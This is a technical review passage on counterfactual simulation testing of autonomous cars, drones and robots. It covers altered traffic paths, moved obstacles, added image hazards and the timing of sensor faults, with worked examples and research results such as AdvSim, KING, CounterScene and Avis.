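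The beach tests show how easily a requirement can leave out an upper limit. The drift rule applied to every wind of 23 mph or more, including hurricanes, in which no drone could meet it. The flight that ended in the lake in a 30 mph wind broke the rule, though that wind was twice the 15 mph in which the drones had to complete their missions. The result is still useful for deciding when to ground the drones.

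Operating limits also have to specify where to measure the wind. In the take-off accident, a reading between the buildings could have been well within the limit even though the wind above the roofs exceeded it.

If the canyon drone's manual permits gusts of up to 10.3 m/s, a crash at 13 m/s shows how much reserve the drone has beyond its limit, and the objection has some merit. The objection doesn't apply to a gust that still peaks at 10 m/s but builds up faster or arrives as the drone turns. The drone is supposed to cope with that gust, so a crash means that either the software or the manual is wrong.

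## Altered paths of targets, traffic and obstacles

An operating manual can limit the wind a drone flies in, but not where a lost hiker walks or when another driver changes lanes. To test how the ego vehicle handles such movements, engineers usually alter the paths that others took in a recording or an earlier test.

### Ways to change a path

The simplest change is to shift the other actor's motion in time, so that it visits the same places at the same speeds but earlier or later. An engineer can also keep the path and change the speed, so that a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.0 metres per second instead of 1.4. Both changes keep a car on the road if its original path stayed on it, but either can make the car collide with another vehicle in the recording, so the engineer has to check for collisions.

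Bending the path takes more care, because a real car can't slide sideways or turn on the spot. A common safeguard is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel that steers and one rear wheel that follows. In its simplest form,

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = v\kappa, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the car's position, $\theta$ is its heading and $v$ is its speed. The generator chooses the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn, and the equations produce the path. Limits on both keep the path drivable. A car doing 12 metres per second around a bend of 30 metres' radius has a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa$, or 4.8 metres per second squared, which is hard cornering but possible on dry asphalt. With a radius of 15 metres it would need 9.6, and its tyres would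 lose their grip.

The last option is to replace the intention behind the path. For example, a driver who gave way in the recording now goes first, and a model of driver behaviour generates the new path. This changes the speed, line and timing together, so the engineer can attribute a crash to the decision not to give way, but not to any one of those three changes.

### A cut-in half a second later

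Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 20 metres per second when a car doing 12 pulls into its lane, leaving a gap of 15 metres. The software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, about the most that dry asphalt allows. All these values are invented. The gap keeps shrinking until the two speeds match, and by then it has shrunk by

$$\Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2a} = 8 \times 0.5 + \frac{8^2}{2 \times 8} = 8 \text{ metres}$$

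where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed, $\tau$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the braking rate. The ego vehicle ends up 7 metres behind the other car, which is a comfortable pass.

If the other car follows the same path half a second later, it enters the lane at the same place on the road, but by then the ego vehicle has travelled another 10 metres.

| Delay to the other car | Gap when it enters the lane | Result |
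|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m | 7 m to spare |
| 0.25 s | 10 m | 2 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | Collision, closing at 6.9 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 3 m | Collision, closing at 8 m/s |

The software needs a gap of 8 metres, so the failure boundary is a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the same car arrived half a second early, the gap would be 25 metres, so an engineer who tried only earlier arrivals would conclude that the software handles this cut-in well.

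### AdvSim and KING

In a recording with dozens of road users, nobody knows in advance whose path to change or how, so *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) automates the search. It picks a vehicle close enough to reach the ego vehicle, then varies that vehicle's starting state, acceleration and curvature within set limits. Each trial produces a new path, and the program uses the results so far to choose the next one.

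Moving a vehicle also changes what the ego vehicle's lidar would detect. AdvSim deletes the moved vehicle's old points from the recording, fills in the background they hid, adds the vehicle at its new position and removes the points it now blocks. Most earlier methods gave the planning software every road user's exact position, so they could not reveal failures that begin when one road user hides another. In one of AdvSim's scenes, the ego vehicle hits a crossing pedestrian after the search changes the path of a nearby bus.

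Changing one vehicle's path raised the collision rate of all four driving systems that Wang and colleagues tested. The rate rose from 8.5 to 32.0 percent for the system that initially had the fewest collisions, and from 14.5 to 42.2 percent for the worst affected. In these open-loop tests, each system planned the next five seconds from one second of lidar data, and the plan counted as a collision if it ran into anyone. A real car would replan many times in five seconds and might avoid some of these crashes.

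*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar search in a closed loop in CARLA, so the ego vehicle could respond to each altered path. It calculates how a small change to each steering and pedal command would affect the distance between the vehicles, then adjusts all the commands together. To save time, this calculation leaves out how the ego vehicle's response would change, but the next simulation includes that response. An altered path counts only if the other vehicles stay on the road and don't hit each other.

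With three minutes of computing per route, KING found a collision in 82.5 percent of 240 starting scenes. The best of five other search methods found one in 68.3 percent, and random search found one in 66.7 percent, so most of the more sophisticated alternatives had little or no advantage over random search.

Paths from both tools tend to be dangerous mainly for the driving system they were made for. In the AdvSim tests, the system that collided in 32.0 percent of the scenes made for it collided in only 6.8 percent of those made for a simpler system, a lower rate than in the unaltered recordings. Hanselmann and colleagues trained one system further on ordinary traffic alone, and its collision rate on a set of KING scenes fell from 100 to 57 percent. They suggest that a different driving style may be enough to avoid a collision when other traffic follows a fixed path. A new software version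 can therefore pass an old variant just by reaching the junction a second later, so the engineer should repeat the search for dangerous paths before calling the fault repaired.

### Crashes from a model of ordinary driving

Limits on acceleration and turning rule out physically impossible driving, but a car can still make a bizarre swerve across two lanes into the ego vehicle without exceeding them. In *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024) try to keep the driving plausible too. They start with a behaviour model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict how a vehicle will move. They then make small changes to the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than editing the predicted path directly, until the network predicts a path that ends in a collision.

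If $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights, the network's fit to real traffic gets worse by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the fit worsens in each direction. Dyro and colleagues find the directions in which it worsens fastest and forbid any movement along them. They also limit the total size of the change to a radius $r$. The altered network should then still drive much as people do, apart from the crash.

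Researchers generated 505 crashes from recordings without collisions and sorted them into eight groups by speed and angle. They tested a simple policy that brakes hard if it predicts another vehicle will come too close, assuming that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. The policy braked in every crash in the four fastest groups. In the two slowest groups, mostly side impacts, it failed to brake in 59 and 55 percent of crashes. A policy that assumes other cars will go straight can miss the danger from a slow car that is about to turn into its path.

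The perfect scores at high speed mean less, because any braking counted as correct, whether or not it helped. In one of those groups, all 91 crashes involved a vehicle coming from behind, where braking is more likely to make things worse.

The choice of $r$ also weakens the claim to realism. Dyro and colleagues adjusted $r$ on 10 scenes until each contained a mild collision, which they judged by eye. It is therefore the amount of change needed to cause a crash, and does not measure how often people drive that way.

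### CounterScene

Traffic often stays safe because someone waits, slows down or keeps a gap. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the road user whose caution kept a recorded scene safe and removes that caution.

The program first looks for the point where each actor's recorded path comes closest to the ego vehicle's. If the two were travelling in different directions, it gives the actor a danger score of

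$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed and $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds between their arrivals. Suppose a van crosses the ego vehicle's route 1.5 seconds behind it, at a relative speed of 12 metres per second, and a cyclist crosses 3.5 seconds behind it at 8. The van scores 6 and the cyclist 2, so the van's patience mattered more. For vehicles travelling the same way, the score is the relative speed divided by the smallest distance plus one metre. Crossing conflicts take priority over these whatever the scores.

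A diffusion model then generates new paths for everyone. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until plausible traffic remains. During this process the program pushes the chosen actor, and nobody else, towards the place where the two routes meet. It also shrinks the difference between the arrival times $t_e$ and $t_a$ of the ego vehicle and the actor:

$$\Delta t' = |t_e - t_a|\,(1-p), \qquad p \ge 0.5$$

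Here $p$ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. A difference of 2 seconds becomes 1 second at the halfway point and 0.2 seconds at $p = 0.9$. The push is 15 times as strong at the end as at the start, and a penalty on jerky movement keeps the path smooth. The model advances the scene half a second at a time and feeds the new positions back in, so the other actors can brake or steer in response.

Jing and colleagues call the result a minimal counterfactual because only one actor's behaviour changes directly. However, the method aims for simultaneous arrival, not the smallest loss of caution that would cause a crash. In the cut-in example, it would keep delaying the other car well beyond 0.35 seconds.

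Jing and colleagues compared CounterScene with five other generators on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. They kept the most dangerous of each generator's 16 attempts per scene. The table omits two generators whose average collision rate never exceeded 4 percent. The last column gives the average distance between the generated and recorded paths, which they use as a measure of realism.

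| Generator | Collisions, 1–4 s | Collisions, 5–7 s | Collisions, 8–10 s | Distance from recording, 8–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 3.3% | 14.7% | 22.7% | 1.88 m |
| CCDiff | 1.3% | 8.7% | 12.3% | 2.09 m |
| STRIVE | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| VAE | 1.3% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 3.09 m |

Jing and colleagues treat CCDiff as the strongest rival because only CounterScene stays closer to the recordings. Their main comparison is therefore between CounterScene's long-range collision rate of 22.7 percent and CCDiff's 12.3 percent. STRIVE caused more long-range collisions than CCDiff, so CounterScene's lead over it is smaller, but still clear. On nuPlan, a second set of recordings that none of the generators had trained on, CounterScene caused fewer collisions than CCDiff at 3 and 5 seconds. At 7 seconds the two tied at 40.2 percent, and CounterScene again stayed closer to the recordings.

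Choosing the right actor affected realism more than the collision rate. With the rest of the generator unchanged, CounterScene's choice led to collisions in 11.0 percent of cases and a random choice in 10.0 percent. But the paths were on average 0.72 metres from the recording with CounterScene's choice and 1.02 metres with a random one. The generator can still force a crash with the wrong actor, but it has to distort that actor's driving more. Timing had a larger effect on collisions, and without the shrinking arrival gap the rate fell from 11.0 to 7.5 percent.

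At 8 to 10 seconds, the ego vehicle braked hard in only 1.8 percent of CounterScene's runs, so it made no emergency stop in most of the collisions. It may have had no time to brake, in which case the crashes are weak evidence about driving software. Or it may have been a poor driver, and a better one might have avoided them.

CounterScene begins with a safe scene and makes it dangerous. An engineer who starts with a failed test would instead need to look for the actor whose extra caution would have prevented the crash.

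### Moving obstacles around a drone

Drone tests of this kind have mostly changed obstacles. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) introduced Surrealist, a tool that begins by rebuilding a real flight in simulation. The real drone, running PX4, had flown around a cargo container in an empty car park. Surrealist received the flight log but not the container's size or position. It placed a small box in the simulated drone's way and altered the box until the simulated flight matched the real one.

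The search adjusts one property at a time:

1. Move the box 4 metres one way, then 4 metres the other way, and simulate both.
2. Keep whichever position gives the better match, and continue in that direction.
3. Double the step after a run of successes, or halve it if neither direction helps.
4. Do the same for the box's other properties, such as its length, height and angle.

In the best of 10 attempts, the simulated path stayed within 75 centimetres of the real one. All the simulated paths were close to the original, but the boxes differed between attempts. Inferring the surroundings from a flight log is the abduction step in Pearl's procedure, and its limit is that several different surroundings can explain the same flight. If the simulated box is wrong, changing the scenario could affect the flight differently than the same change would in the real car park.

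Surrealist then adds a second obstacle and moves it to make the flight harder. It tries to lower this number:

$$\min_{p}\sum_{o} d(p,o) \;+\; 2\,\min_{p,\,o} d(p,o)$$

where $d(p,o)$ is the distance from a point $p$ on the flight path to an obstacle $o$. The first term draws the drone into places where every obstacle is near, and the second draws it close to one of them. The search found layouts in which the drone flew erratically and sometimes crashed. These harder tests grew from a flight that existed only in simulation, so the experiment did not carry a real flight all the way through to a new failure.

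Moving an obstacle very slightly can change the outcome. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of search to produce about 5,000 simulated flights. Four of them differed only slightly in the position of one obstacle, yet one flight was smooth and safe and another ended in a crash. In a third, the drone wavered in front of the gap but kept its distance. Between 64 and 89 percent of unsafe moments followed erratic steering commands of this kind, so a flight in which the drone visibly wavers would make a good seed scenario. All the obstacles were stationary because PX4's avoidance software does not support moving ones.

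Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, also adapted Surrealist for a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. From five simple layouts, such as a corridor and a pair of boxes, the tool produced 429 tests for an experimental navigation program. Using that program, the robot reached its goal in 40.3 percent of the tests. It had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, either entering them and triggering an emergency stop or failing to enter gaps that were wide enough.

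A newer program succeeded in 71.2 percent of the same tests. That comparison is biased toward the newer program because the search had aimed those tests at the older one's weaknesses. But the newer program still succeeded in 68.3 percent of 422 tests aimed at its own weaknesses, so it seems to be better. The tool can also move the robot's starting point so that the robot approaches the same doorway from a different angle.

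Each of these searches needs many simulations. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) presents a surrogate model that predicts a drone's smallest clearance before the flight is simulated. Using the model raised the share of critical tests from about 10 to 42 percent.

### A different path for the person being followed

None of these drone and robot experiments changes the path of a person the drone is trying to follow. AutonomyLens, the design behind the canyon example, proposes such changes as follow-up tests. The traffic and obstacle results are only indirect evidence for these tests, because those searches look for collisions and a tracking drone can fail without hitting anything. In the canyon, a search that minimised clearance would push the drone towards the trees. A search for tracking failures should instead maximise the longest time the person is out of view,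 and the drone fails the test if that time reaches 10 seconds.

Suppose the engineer wants the person to turn under the pines 12 seconds later, at 102 seconds, when the gust has ended but satellite positioning is still out. If the person keeps walking up the creek at 1.2 metres per second, they will turn 14 metres farther on, under different trees. If the drone then keeps them in view, the reason could be either the calmer air or thinner foliage. Having the person stop at the original turning point for 12 seconds keeps the trees the same. But a stationary person may be easier to track, so the engineer should also test the pause with the gust delayed by 12 seconds, which keeps the wind at the turn the same as in the original test.

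The engineer could bend the route to find out how much cover it takes to hide the person, moving the path under the trees outwards a metre at a time until the drone keeps the person in view. A walker can stop or turn almost on the spot, so the bicycle model would be too strict, and limits on walking speed and steep ground would work better. Replacing the intention is also realistic in search and rescue, because a lost person who hears the drone may walk into the open and wave, while a frightened child may hide.

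### Hazards added to real images

An engineer can also add a new obstacle instead of changing a path. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edits photographs from nuScenes to add hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. It defines 21 kinds of hazard and uses an AI model that reads images to select the ones that suit each of 850 scenes. Of the 17,850 combinations, 3,446 were suitable, and 3,181 of those passed a quality check. People then inspected 168 of the approved images and accepted 163.

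Each edited scene is paired with its original. The planner under test receives the same instructions and driving history for both, so only the images differ. Luo and colleagues mark the region the car must stay out of and check whether the planned path enters it.

All seven planners entered the forbidden region in most edited scenes, from 78.1 percent for the best planner to 92.1 percent for the worst. Adding the hazard shifted their planned paths by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, mostly along the road rather than sideways around the hazard. The planner that changed its path most was not the safest. Some of the shift may come from the editing itself. Adding a harmless object, such as a bicycle on the pavement, would show how much.

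These are open-loop results too, so a planner that reacted late had no later chance to avoid the hazard. The quality check covered whether the hazard was plausible and visible and whether it was clear what the driver had to do, but the stated criteria did not include stopping distance. At 10 metres per second, a car needs more than 6 metres to stop on dry asphalt even if it brakes at once, so a hole 5 metres ahead would count against a planner that could not have stopped in time. The small changes in the planned paths suggest that in many of the failures the planner did not respond to the hazard, but the 78 percent should not be read as a rate of avoidable crashes.

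### Collisions that no driver could avoid

In the cut-in example, a delay of 0.6 seconds leaves a gap of 3 metres, but even a driver who braked the instant the other car crossed the line would need 4 metres to avoid a collision. If swerving is also impossible, every version of the software crashes, so the test can't distinguish a good version from a bad one. Trying to fix this "failure" could make the software worse, for instance by making the car brake for every vehicle in the next lane.

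One way to exclude these tests is to calculate what is physically possible, as ScenePilot does. Instant braking avoids the crash for delays up to 0.55 seconds, and the software fails from 0.35 seconds, so the useful variants have delays between 0.35 and 0.55 seconds. But instant braking is a harsh standard, because a delay of 0.5 seconds leaves the driver an eighth of a second to react, which is too short for any human. An attentive person might do better by noticing the other car drift towards the line, so whether a human could avoid the crash depends on when the reaction time is measured from.

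AdvSim guarantees an escape in a different way. It rejects any altered path that would collide with the ego vehicle's recorded route, which a person drove. If the software crashes, there is strong evidence that it could have avoided the crash by driving as the person did, because a real car has already driven that route. But the search also discards every test in which the recorded route is blocked and the driver has to find a new one. It would discard most of ExceptionDrive, where the hazard often sits on the recorded route.

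Hanselmann and colleagues tested a rule-based program on each KING scene, giving it the exact position of every road user. It failed to find a safe path in about 20 percent of the scenes, so the other collisions were avoidable in principle. However, the program can predict movements that a car relying on its own sensors could not, so some of the scenes it solved may be unfair tests of such a car. It also crashed in 3.7 percent of ordinary test routes through busy junctions, so a safe path may have existed in some of the scenes it failed.

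The expert should take over only when the conflict starts, as in Waymo's comparison with a model of a human driver. Here, the conflict starts when the other car first leaves its original path. If the expert takes over earlier, it may never meet that car.

Even an unavoidable collision can show how well the software limits the damage. With the 0.6 second delay, the software hits the other car at a closing speed of 8 metres per second because it hasn't started braking. Braking immediately would halve that speed and cut the energy of the impact to a quarter. The software's earlier choices also matter. If it had been passing the slower traffic at 15 metres per second instead of 20, it could have taken half a second to react to a car pulling in 3 metres ahead and still matched that car's speed with almost a metre to spare.

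## Earlier and later sensor faults

In the cut-in example, a half-second delay turned a comfortable pass into a crash. The effect of a sensor fault can depend just as much on timing. Losing satellite positioning may do no harm while the drone is over the open creek, but the same loss ten seconds later may end the mission. An engineer can find the dangerous moments by moving the fault earlier or later and keeping the rest of the test the same.

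### Kinds of sensor fault

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked lens. It can cause an error, which is a difference between a measured value and the correct one. An error can lead to a failure, in which part or all of the vehicle stops doing what it should. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) starts from these definitions and sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these.

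In a simulated test, a fault's effect on the data matters more than its origin. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) groups faults into wrong values, wrong timing and missing data. The benchmark is for forecasting models, but the grouping also suits vehicles. In the formulas below, adapted from *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025), $h(t)$ is the correct reading at time $t$.

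| Fault | What the software receives | Example in the canyon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nothing | Satellite positioning drops out |
| Bias | $h(t) + b$ | The compass reads 10 degrees too high |
| Drift | $h(t) + d(t)$, where $d$ grows | The altitude reading slowly creeps upwards |
| Delay | $h(t - \tau)$ | Camera images arrive 300 milliseconds late |
| Frozen value | $h(t_0)$, the last good reading | The camera keeps repeating its image from 92 s |
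| Intermittent dropout | $h(t)$ with probability $p$, otherwise nothing | A loose cable loses one image in ten |

Complete loss of a sensor is often the easiest fault to handle, because the software can detect it and switch to another sensor. A frozen reading, however, can look normal for some time. To test such faults, Possenti and colleagues offer a toolkit of 94 fault-injection routines, each with four levels of severity. The toolkit schedules faults in bursts that an engineer can reproduce exactly.

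The same fault can matter far more in one sensor than in another. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Baidu's Apollo through 100 simulated scenarios per fault. They counted a safety violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault, so each violation comes from a counterfactual pair of runs. Tilting the camera caused 0.6 violations on average, while tilting the lidar caused 95. Apollo relies on lidar for distances, and lidar data can make up for a badly aimed camera.

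### Why the moment matters

The effect of a fault depends on what the vehicle is doing when the fault starts. Flight software may use different code to handle a lost sensor during take-off, cruising and landing, so a mistake in the code for one phase may not exist in the others. A drone has more room to recover at higher altitude. A delayed position reading causes a larger error at higher speed. If the reading is 100 milliseconds late, it is off by 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second and by 7.5 metres at 75 metres per second. The time left before the next obstacle or turn also limits how the software can respond.

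*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports how camera dropouts affect different manoeuvres. The driving software ran on an embedded computer like those used in vehicles, while a simulator supplied the images. When 10 percent of the images were lost, the car completed 94 percent of its runs when following another vehicle and 89 percent on sharp bends, but only 55 percent when overtaking. The tests compared manoeuvres rather than starting times within one drive, but they suggest that a dropout is more dangerous if it begins as the car pulls out to overtake.

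Abboush and colleagues found that the effect of a fault changed during a single test drive. When they delayed the signal from the accelerator pedal sensor, the system kept the engine stable for the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed deviated enough to violate the safety requirements.

### Moving the outage in the canyon

As in the first example of an earlier fault, starting the satellite outage before 92 seconds gives the software more time to switch to a backup before the gust at 95 seconds. But it also means the drone has flown longer without satellites when it passes closest to a branch, at 100 seconds.

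Suppose the backup estimates position from an accelerometer that has a constant bias $b$. After $t$ seconds, the position is wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

Even a bias of 0.05 metres per second squared produces an error of 10 metres in 20 seconds. In the table, every outage lasts 20 seconds and only its start time varies. All the values are invented.

| Outage | Time to settle before the gust | Position error at 100 s |
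|---|---|---|
| 70–90 s | Outage already over | None |
| 82–102 s | 13 s | 8.1 m |
| 87–107 s | 8 s | 4.2 m |
| 92–112 s (seed) | 3 s | 1.6 m |
| 97–117 s | Starts during the gust | 0.2 m |
| 103–123 s | Starts after the gust | None yet |

If the software needs five seconds to settle, an outage that starts at 87 seconds may let the drone keep the person in view. But the position error at 100 seconds is 2.6 metres larger than in the seed scenario, where the drone cleared the branch by 1.8 metres. If the drone uses a stored map to avoid trees, and the error carries it towards the left wall, it will hit the branch, so the earlier outage would have prevented the tracking failure but caused a crash.

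An outage from 70 to 90 seconds ends before the person reaches the pines, and one that starts at 103 seconds misses the gust. The dangerous starting times may therefore lie in a band with safe times on both sides, which calls for a sweep rather than bisection.

The engineer also has to decide what to hold fixed when moving the fault. Keeping the outage at 20 seconds moves its end along with its start. If the end stays at 112 seconds, an earlier outage is also longer, so the test changes both its start time and its length. A fault can be set to start at a fixed time or at an event, such as the person's turn under the pines. If a variant makes the person walk more slowly, an outage that starts at 92 seconds will come before the turn, whereas one tied to the turn will still start two seconds after it.

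### A hundred thousand choices each second

Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, calculate how many faults an engineer could inject into a simple drone with seven sensors and no backups. Any combination of the seven can fail, which gives $2^7 - 1 = 127$ possibilities. If the software reads its sensors 1,000 times a second, and a failure can start at any reading, there are

$$(2^7 - 1) \times 10^3 = 127{,}000$$

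choices for each second of flight. An 80-second flight has about 10 million. Simulating them one after another at normal speed would take nearly 26 years, even without any tests in which sensors fail at different times.

Testing a sensor failure at every possible moment is impractical, and most of the tests would be nearly identical because a failure usually has the same effect a thousandth of a second later. But some bugs appear only when the sensor fails within a short period, and testing random moments can miss them.

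### The bugs behind Avis

Avis is a tool that looks for badly timed sensor failures in the drone autopilots ArduPilot and PX4. Before building it, Taylor and colleagues reviewed 394 bug reports that the two projects resolved between 2016 and 2019. They removed duplicates, unclear reports and problems unrelated to the flight software, which left 215 bugs. Mishandled sensor failures accounted for 20 percent of these bugs and 40 percent of those that caused crashes. About a third of the sensor bugs had serious consequences.

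One bug that Avis later found shows why timing matters. When the inertial sensors that measure the drone's motion fail near the end of a landing, ArduPilot detects the failure and starts to fly home using satellite positioning. This is reasonable at normal altitude, where an error of a few metres in height does little harm, but close to the ground satellite positioning is too imprecise for the manoeuvre, and the drone crashes. Taylor and colleagues could reproduce the crash by making the sensors fail when the drone was less than 2 metres up. If the software had checked the drone's altitude first, it could have finished landing.

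The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight. Taylor and colleagues estimate that random injection would need nearly 10 hours for a 98 percent chance of finding the bug, which Avis found in an hour.

### Injecting faults when the flight mode changes

Avis concentrates on changes of flight mode, such as from take-off to following waypoints. Its search works like this:

1. Fly the mission without faults and record when the mode changes.
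2. Go to the first change and try each combination of sensor failures there, then do the same at the later changes.
3. If the drone survives a run, keep that run's failures and look for its mode changes. Add further failures at those points in later runs.
4. Return to each original change one time step later, and repeat.

This order covers different parts of the flight early in the search, while an ordinary search that steps through the flight from one end spends most of its time on nearly identical tests. Avis also skips some combinations of faults. If losing the compass alone causes a failure at some moment, it doesn't test losing the compass together with another sensor at that moment. It also treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, which cuts the number of checks for three compasses from 21 to 5.

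Avis reports a failure if the drone hits something, its software crashes, or its flight differs too much from normal. Avis compares the drone's position, acceleration and mode with those from several fault-free runs. The flight differs too much if it is farther from every fault-free run than any two of those runs are from each other. Developers can exempt modes such as returning to the launch point, because abandoning a mission may be the right response to a broken sensor.

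### The comparison with Bayesian Fault Injection

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) introduced the main competing method, Bayesian Fault Injection, for cars. The method uses machine learning and a model of the vehicle's motion to predict which faults, in which situations, are most likely to make the vehicle unsafe. The paper reports that this made fault testing 3,690 times faster.

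Taylor and colleagues wrote their own version for drones. They also made an improved version that used Avis's search order, and they added random injection as a baseline. Every method had two hours for each of two short missions, in which a simulated drone climbed to 20 metres, flew around a square and landed. The table shows how many unsafe conditions each method found.

| Method | Total | Take-off | Manual flight | Waypoints | Landing |
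|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avis | 165 | 60 | 37 | 44 | 24 |
| Improved Bayesian Fault Injection | 70 | 4 | 32 | 35 | 1 |
| Bayesian Fault Injection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random injection | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

(The paper gives 70 as the total for the improved version, although its figures for the four parts of the flight add up to 72.)

Avis was 2.4 times as efficient as the improved version. It found 82 times as many unsafe conditions as the plain version, but that comparison means little. The plain version took about 10 seconds to assess each possible fault, so it could assess only about 720 in two hours. It also worked through the flight in an inefficient order that the original method does not require.

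Avis gained most of its advantage during take-off and landing, where it found 84 unsafe conditions and the improved version found 5. The two methods were much closer in the rest of the flight. The learned model predicted poorly during take-off and landing because it had few examples from those short phases, while Avis needed no examples to test them.

### New bugs and old ones

Avis found ten previously unknown bugs, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4. The developers had confirmed two of them when the paper appeared. The improved version of Bayesian Fault Injection found four of the ten.

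In one of the new bugs, an earlier fault was more dangerous than a later one. The drone was climbing to 20 metres, where it would switch from take-off to its next mode. An accelerometer failure after that switch did not cause a crash, because the drone was holding its altitude. When the accelerometer failed at 18 metres, the drone climbed past its target and then tried to land. The software overestimated the drone's altitude and did not stop it from hitting the ground.

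Other bugs did not need such precise timing. ArduPilot could crash if the compass failed at any point between two waypoints, because it kept using old readings as the drone turned. The improved version of Bayesian Fault Injection found this bug too.

Taylor and colleagues also put five known bugs back into the software to test whether Avis would find them. It found all five, each within 21 simulations. The improved version of Bayesian Fault Injection found two, and the other methods found none. One of the five bugs appeared only after two failures. PX4 could cope with losing either satellite positioning or the battery sensor, but flew away if it lost both.

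These results cover only failures in which a sensor stops working, reports that it has failed and never recovers. Avis did not test drift, delays, frozen values or intermittent dropouts. When failures are permanent, a fault that starts earlier also lasts longer, so the effects of start time and duration are hard to separate.

The simulated flights also had no bad weather, and Taylor and colleagues chose the five old bugs partly because they appear without it. In their survey, only 47 percent of sensor bugs appeared under default settings. Finding all five is therefore good evidence that Avis can find this kind of bug, but it gives little indication of how many sensor bugs Avis would miss overall.

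### Choosing the moment on cars

Researchers studying cars have paid less attention to when a fault starts. Tian and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings of each fault, such as the length and angle of rain streaks on a lens, but the fault models they describe in full have no starting time. Abboush and colleagues used AI language models to choose which sensor should fail, but a test engineer still chose when it should fail.

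In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested fault timing directly, using the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator. They changed bits in the computer's memory to corrupt the neural network that interprets the sensor data, rather than introducing faults in the sensors themselves. In one set of runs, the fault started at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds. In the other, it started when the situation became risky, for instance when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead with less than a safe gap.

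| Result | Random moment | Risky moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe following distance | 31% | 42.25% |
| Lane departure | 68% | 76% |
| Forward collision | 21.5% | 24.5% |
| Side collision | 59% | 61% |
| Average time to a hazard | 6.50 s | 3.64 s |

Choosing when the fault occurred made hazards more common and much quicker to develop, but had only a small effect on collisions. One reason may be that the random faults were already well timed, since Zhao and colleagues picked the 20 to 40 second period for its high speeds and shrinking gaps. A wider range of times would have been a fairer test of how much timing matters.

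Which bits were corrupted mattered more than when the fault started. Zhao and colleagues got these results with bits they had selected for their effect on the car's planned path. With randomly chosen bits, following distance became unsafe in only 0.5 percent of runs, whether the fault started at a random moment or a risky one.

### A fault during a racing overtake

In *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025) test software for a driverless racing car. In one scenario, the car is doing 270 kilometres per hour and starts 100 metres behind an opponent doing 220. As the overtake begins, it loses satellite positioning and its optical sensors, and its other motion and position data arrive 100 milliseconds late. The car wobbles but completes the overtake and stops safely.

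In a second version, the position estimate from the lidar and motion sensors arrives 500 milliseconds late. At 270 kilometres per hour, the car travels 37.5 metres in that time. It can no longer locate itself, hits the opponent and leaves the track.

The fault starts at the same point in both versions, so the comparison shows the effect of a longer delay, not of an earlier or later fault. It places the failure boundary between 100 and 500 milliseconds for a fault at the start of an overtake. The same software could also test timing, because it can trigger a fault at a chosen lap and distance along the track. An engineer could keep the delay at 500 milliseconds but start it on the straight before the overtake, where the car would have more room to stop.

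The team also recreated a real fault from a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, when its car lost 400 milliseconds of motion data as it entered a corner. The position estimate jumped off the track, and the software rejected the estimate and stopped the car safely. Lambertini and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the car had kept going. The simulated car stayed close to its true course until the uncertainty in its position estimate passed the safety limit, and then it stopped. If the estimate had recovered before then, the car could have stayed in the race. This is one of the few counterfactual tests that started from a real fault, but it changed only the response to the fault, not its timing.

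### Errors that pass the built-in checks

Flight software can easily detect Avis's clean failures, but other faults produce believable data that are wrong. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) traces erratic flight-mode changes in PX4 to satellite positioning noise. The fault can therefore cause mode changes that would not occur in a fault-free flight, and a search limited to the fault-free flight's mode changes would miss them.

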